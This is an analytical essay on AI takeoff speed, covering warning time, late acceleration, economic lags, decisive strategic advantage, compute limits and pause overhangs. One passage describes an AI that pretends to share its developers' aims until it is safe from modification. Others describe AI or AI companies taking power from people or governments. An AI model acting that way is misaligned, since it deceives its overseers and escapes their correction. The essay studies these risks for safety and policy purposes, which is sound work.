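A smooth takeoff may not leave time to react, though people who expect one often conclude that it will. Smoothness only means that AI passes through intermediate levels of ability on the way to superintelligence. A system at one of those levels might be the best in the world for only a few weeks, its developer might never release it, and outsiders might not realise what it can do.

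In Greenblatt's example, compute grows 3.3-fold during a one-year takeoff. Suppose a cautious laboratory trains five models at equal steps between the two thresholds. Each model uses 22% more compute than the one before and stays at the frontier for two months. If a training run takes three months, the laboratory has to start each run before the previous one has finished.

### What fits into a year

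A laboratory that doesn't plan such small steps will produce fewer intermediate models. If each generation uses ten times the compute of the last and compute grows fivefold a year, a new generation arrives every 17 months. A one-year takeoff then has about a 70% chance of including a new generation.

Safety research has to keep up with these models. If a team needs six months to design a study, run it and check the results, takeoff will be half over by the time they finish, and the model they studied will be well behind the frontier. Many teams can work in parallel, but a second study that builds on the first would finish just as superintelligence arrived.

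Companies would barely have time to put the first transformative system to use. Even when AI can "readily" do a task in Davidson's sense, an organisation may need up to a year to make the necessary changes. A company that needed the full year and started on the first day of takeoff would finish just as takeoff ended.

In a one-year takeoff, governments would mostly have to rely on powers and agreements they already had, because new laws usually take longer than that. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and then pause frontier development in 2035.

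Smoothness does make mistakes easier to correct, because each system is only slightly better than the last. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* considers an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims until it is safe from modification. If capability might leap, the developers have to get the AI's values right the first time, but with small steps they can shut down a system that pursues the wrong aims and fix the next. Barnett compares the likely damage to that of a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista.

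But each correction takes time. If developers need three months to notice a fault, find its cause and retrain the model, a one-year takeoff gives them four attempts, and by the end of the fourth the system is close to superintelligence.

### When most of the progress comes at the end

The warning is shorter still if progress speeds up during takeoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, takeoff lasts 18 months, with the first half of the capability scale taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

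This result follows from the numbers Gan chose, such as the tenfold rise in research productivity during takeoff. The paper describes them as illustrative and not as estimates.

The table shows how the path changes under other assumptions. The second column follows Gan's equations. The third keeps the 18 months and the growth in compute but holds research productivity constant. The last assumes compute grows at a steady rate and measures progress by the logarithm of training compute, as in the interval formula.

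| Months since the start | Gan's calibration | Constant research productivity | Logarithm of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| 12 | 29% | 55% | 67% |
| 15 | 49% | 75% | 83% |
| 17 | 75% | 91% | 94% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Gan's calibration, takeoff covers a quarter of the scale in its last month. Someone who extrapolated the average pace of the first year would expect takeoff to end after 41 months, nearly two years too late. A takeoff by scaling alone would spread the warning more evenly, because much of the late acceleration comes from AI speeding up research.

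The halfway point also depends on the measure of capability. On Gan's scale, it is the point where AI has made research about 3.2 times as productive as it was at the start. On a scale based on exam results or task length, it could come earlier or later.

Late acceleration also leaves less time for safety research on the strongest systems. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk of catastrophe falls in the second half of the scale, and that safety research accumulates at a constant rate. What researchers learn in the first 15 months then lowers the later risk at any given moment by 73%, while three months of work lowers it by only 23%. If researchers learn much more from powerful systems than from weak ones, they lose more from the short final stretch than these figures show.

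### Why economic statistics might show little

Figures for output or productivity may give governments little warning of takeoff. Davidson expects AI's impact to grow more slowly than its capabilities at first, partly because people are cautious about using new systems. AI well above human level might then remove those delays by speeding up its own deployment or by taking power from the people causing them. Most of the impact could therefore come suddenly, after superhuman AI already exists.

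In his simulations, the median doubling time for world output falls late:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | World output doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years |

Output that doubles in 8.4 years grows by about 9% a year, and output that doubles in 2.4 years grows by about 33%. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model lets companies use AI as soon as it is capable enough. If output lagged three years behind the model, the economy would be growing by only 9% a year two years before full automation. That would be extraordinary for the world economy, but AI would be capable of much more than that growth rate suggested.

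In a one-year takeoff, a one-year lag would hide almost all of the takeoff, because output when superintelligence arrived would reflect the AI that existed just before takeoff began. Statistical offices also need weeks or months to publish their figures and often revise them later.

Davidson expects much shorter lags inside AI research and chip production, because they face fewer regulations and don't require winning over wary customers. AI could therefore speed up its own development while the rest of the economy looked fairly normal. The pace of software progress would be a better warning sign than economic output, but even this warning comes late in his simulations. Two years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 1.2 years, which is within the range Davidson reports for algorithms in specific fields before 2023. A year later, it doubles about every ten weeks, though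 outsiders would see this only if laboratories published the figures.

### How one project could get far ahead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world in a smooth takeoff, even if competitors are never far behind. He put the chance at 30% or more, even if AI progress resembles the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

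He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect as a 30-year lead had then.

Kokotajlo thought an AI company could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published research. Investors or a government could support it for several years, so it wouldn't need to sell its best technology. He also didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

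Critics replied that a company that hoards its discoveries should fall behind, because one that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research and computing power. But a company could sell access to an AI without revealing how it works, much as search companies keep their algorithms secret. Competitors could also pool their research, though Kokotajlo doubted that a large coalition could keep its discoveries from the leader.

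In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he describes a different mistake he found later. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time shrinks if most of the leader's progress comes from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars.

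His correction weakens the argument, but a shorter lead can still be a large part of a short takeoff. Suppose a rival has half the leader's compute, both grow their compute at the same rate, and neither learns from the other. The rival is seven months behind if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and three months behind if it grows 15-fold. At either growth rate, if superintelligence takes 3.3 times as much compute as transformative AI, the leader has covered 58% of the distance between them when the rival reaches transformative AI. If it takes 100 times as much, the leader has covered only 15%.

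In practice, rivals learn from each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Copying helps the follower keep up but does little to help it overtake, since there is less to copy as it gets closer. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that companies can gain control of governments without fighting them, for instance by using advanced AI to lobby them. Barnett agrees that large differences in power don't require a leap in technology. In his example, rifles improved gradually, but countries that could manufacture them had a large advantage over those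 that couldn't.

### How limits on compute lengthen takeoff

If compute determines the length of takeoff, slowing its growth lengthens takeoff by a calculable amount. The interval formula divides by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so halving that logarithm doubles the interval. For fivefold yearly growth, that means cutting the factor to about 2.2, the square root of five. A 3.3-fold gap then takes 18 months to cross instead of nine.

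Whitfill and colleagues find the same proportional relationship when better algorithms also contribute. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which need compute. If $Y$ is the length of task that AI can complete and $C$ is research compute, then in the long run

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log C}{dt}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the return to training compute, $\lambda$ measures how much running more experiments speeds up algorithmic research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of $Y$, because it slows both training and the search for better algorithms.

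One projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown, so the time between milestones also grows.

These estimates assume that AI can't greatly speed up algorithmic research without more chips. If it can, limiting compute adds less time. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. Together they cross a 100-fold gap in effective compute in 1.7 years. Halving both growth rates on a logarithmic scale extends this to 3.4 years, while halving only the rate for physical compute extends it to 2.4 years.

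A one-off cut in compute also differs from a limit on its growth. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that halving the share of compute laboratories use for capability research lengthens an 18-month takeoff only to 22.1 months. The interval formula gives a similar delay of about five months if compute halves during takeoff and then resumes fivefold growth. A cut before takeoff delays both ends of the interval equally, so its length doesn't change.

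Stretching takeoff to 69 months, which Gan finds best for the laboratories jointly, would require cutting the research share from 50% to about 0.06%. A laboratory that made this cut alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

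A takeoff of under a year runs mostly on chips and data centres ordered beforehand, so restricting new purchases after it begins would do little. Governments would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already have.

### What happens to unused chips during a pause

A pause in training can make the later takeoff faster if companies keep buying chips. People call this accumulated capacity a *compute overhang*. Suppose the largest permitted training run stays the same size while the world's chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year. After about 16 months, the supply has grown 3.3-fold, enough to cross Greenblatt's gap in a single run if laboratories can use the extra chips. The pause would have delayed takeoff by about 16 months but removed nearly all the time between transformative AI and superintelligence.

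*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a less extreme result because capability builds up through research over time. If capability research stops just before takeoff but compute keeps doubling every six months, the 18-month takeoff shrinks to 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. A one-year pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

Accumulated chips also make an agreement to pause harder to enforce. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch the leader. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months, even though the visible gap in capability hadn't changed. The longer the agreement lasted, the faster inspectors would have to detect cheating.

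Pausing chip purchases as well would prevent this. In Gan's equations, takeoff would then still last 18 months after a one-year pause. A pause on chip purchases would be harder to agree on, because companies also use chips to serve customers and do safety research.

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, which would be about 4% of a one-year takeoff. Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

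### Are short timelines safer?

The danger of an overhang is one reason some people want transformative AI to arrive sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many at the company think the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case, though its authors don't fully accept it.

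They agree that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better, but argue that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. Fewer chips are available now, and a small number of relatively cautious Western laboratories can coordinate more easily than the larger group that may exist later. Time during takeoff may also be more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems and governments tend to respond only once they can see the effects.

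One commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that moves faster can make takeoff start sooner without making it last longer. Another commenter thought chip production would be easier to restrain than software, because it relies on a fragile supply chain that spans several countries. The point about Western laboratories is also weaker now that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek train their own capable models.

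The claim about chips depends on why transformative AI arrives late. If transformative AI needs a lot of compute and companies keep scaling until they reach it, they will have used up much of their room to scale further, and takeoff should be slower. If it arrives late because governments banned large training runs while companies kept buying chips, takeoff should be faster. The overhang argument therefore supports limiting chip production along with training, but it doesn't show that long timelines are dangerous in themselves.

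If chip stocks keep growing during a pause, the pause adds time before takeoff but shortens takeoff itself. One commenter guessed that six extra months now would shorten takeoff by three months. Gan's equations give a similar ratio, with a one-year pause shortening takeoff by 6.8 months. By Gan's figures, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth at least 1.8 times as much as a month before it. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was ten times as valuable for AI safety research, in which case the pause would do more harm than good.

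Pausing partway through takeoff avoids most of this loss. If laboratories pause for six months at Gan's halfway point and compute keeps growing, the rest of takeoff takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. They gain six months to study much more capable systems, and takeoff shortens by less than a month. But they would have to recognise the halfway point when they reached it and agree on the pause in under three months.
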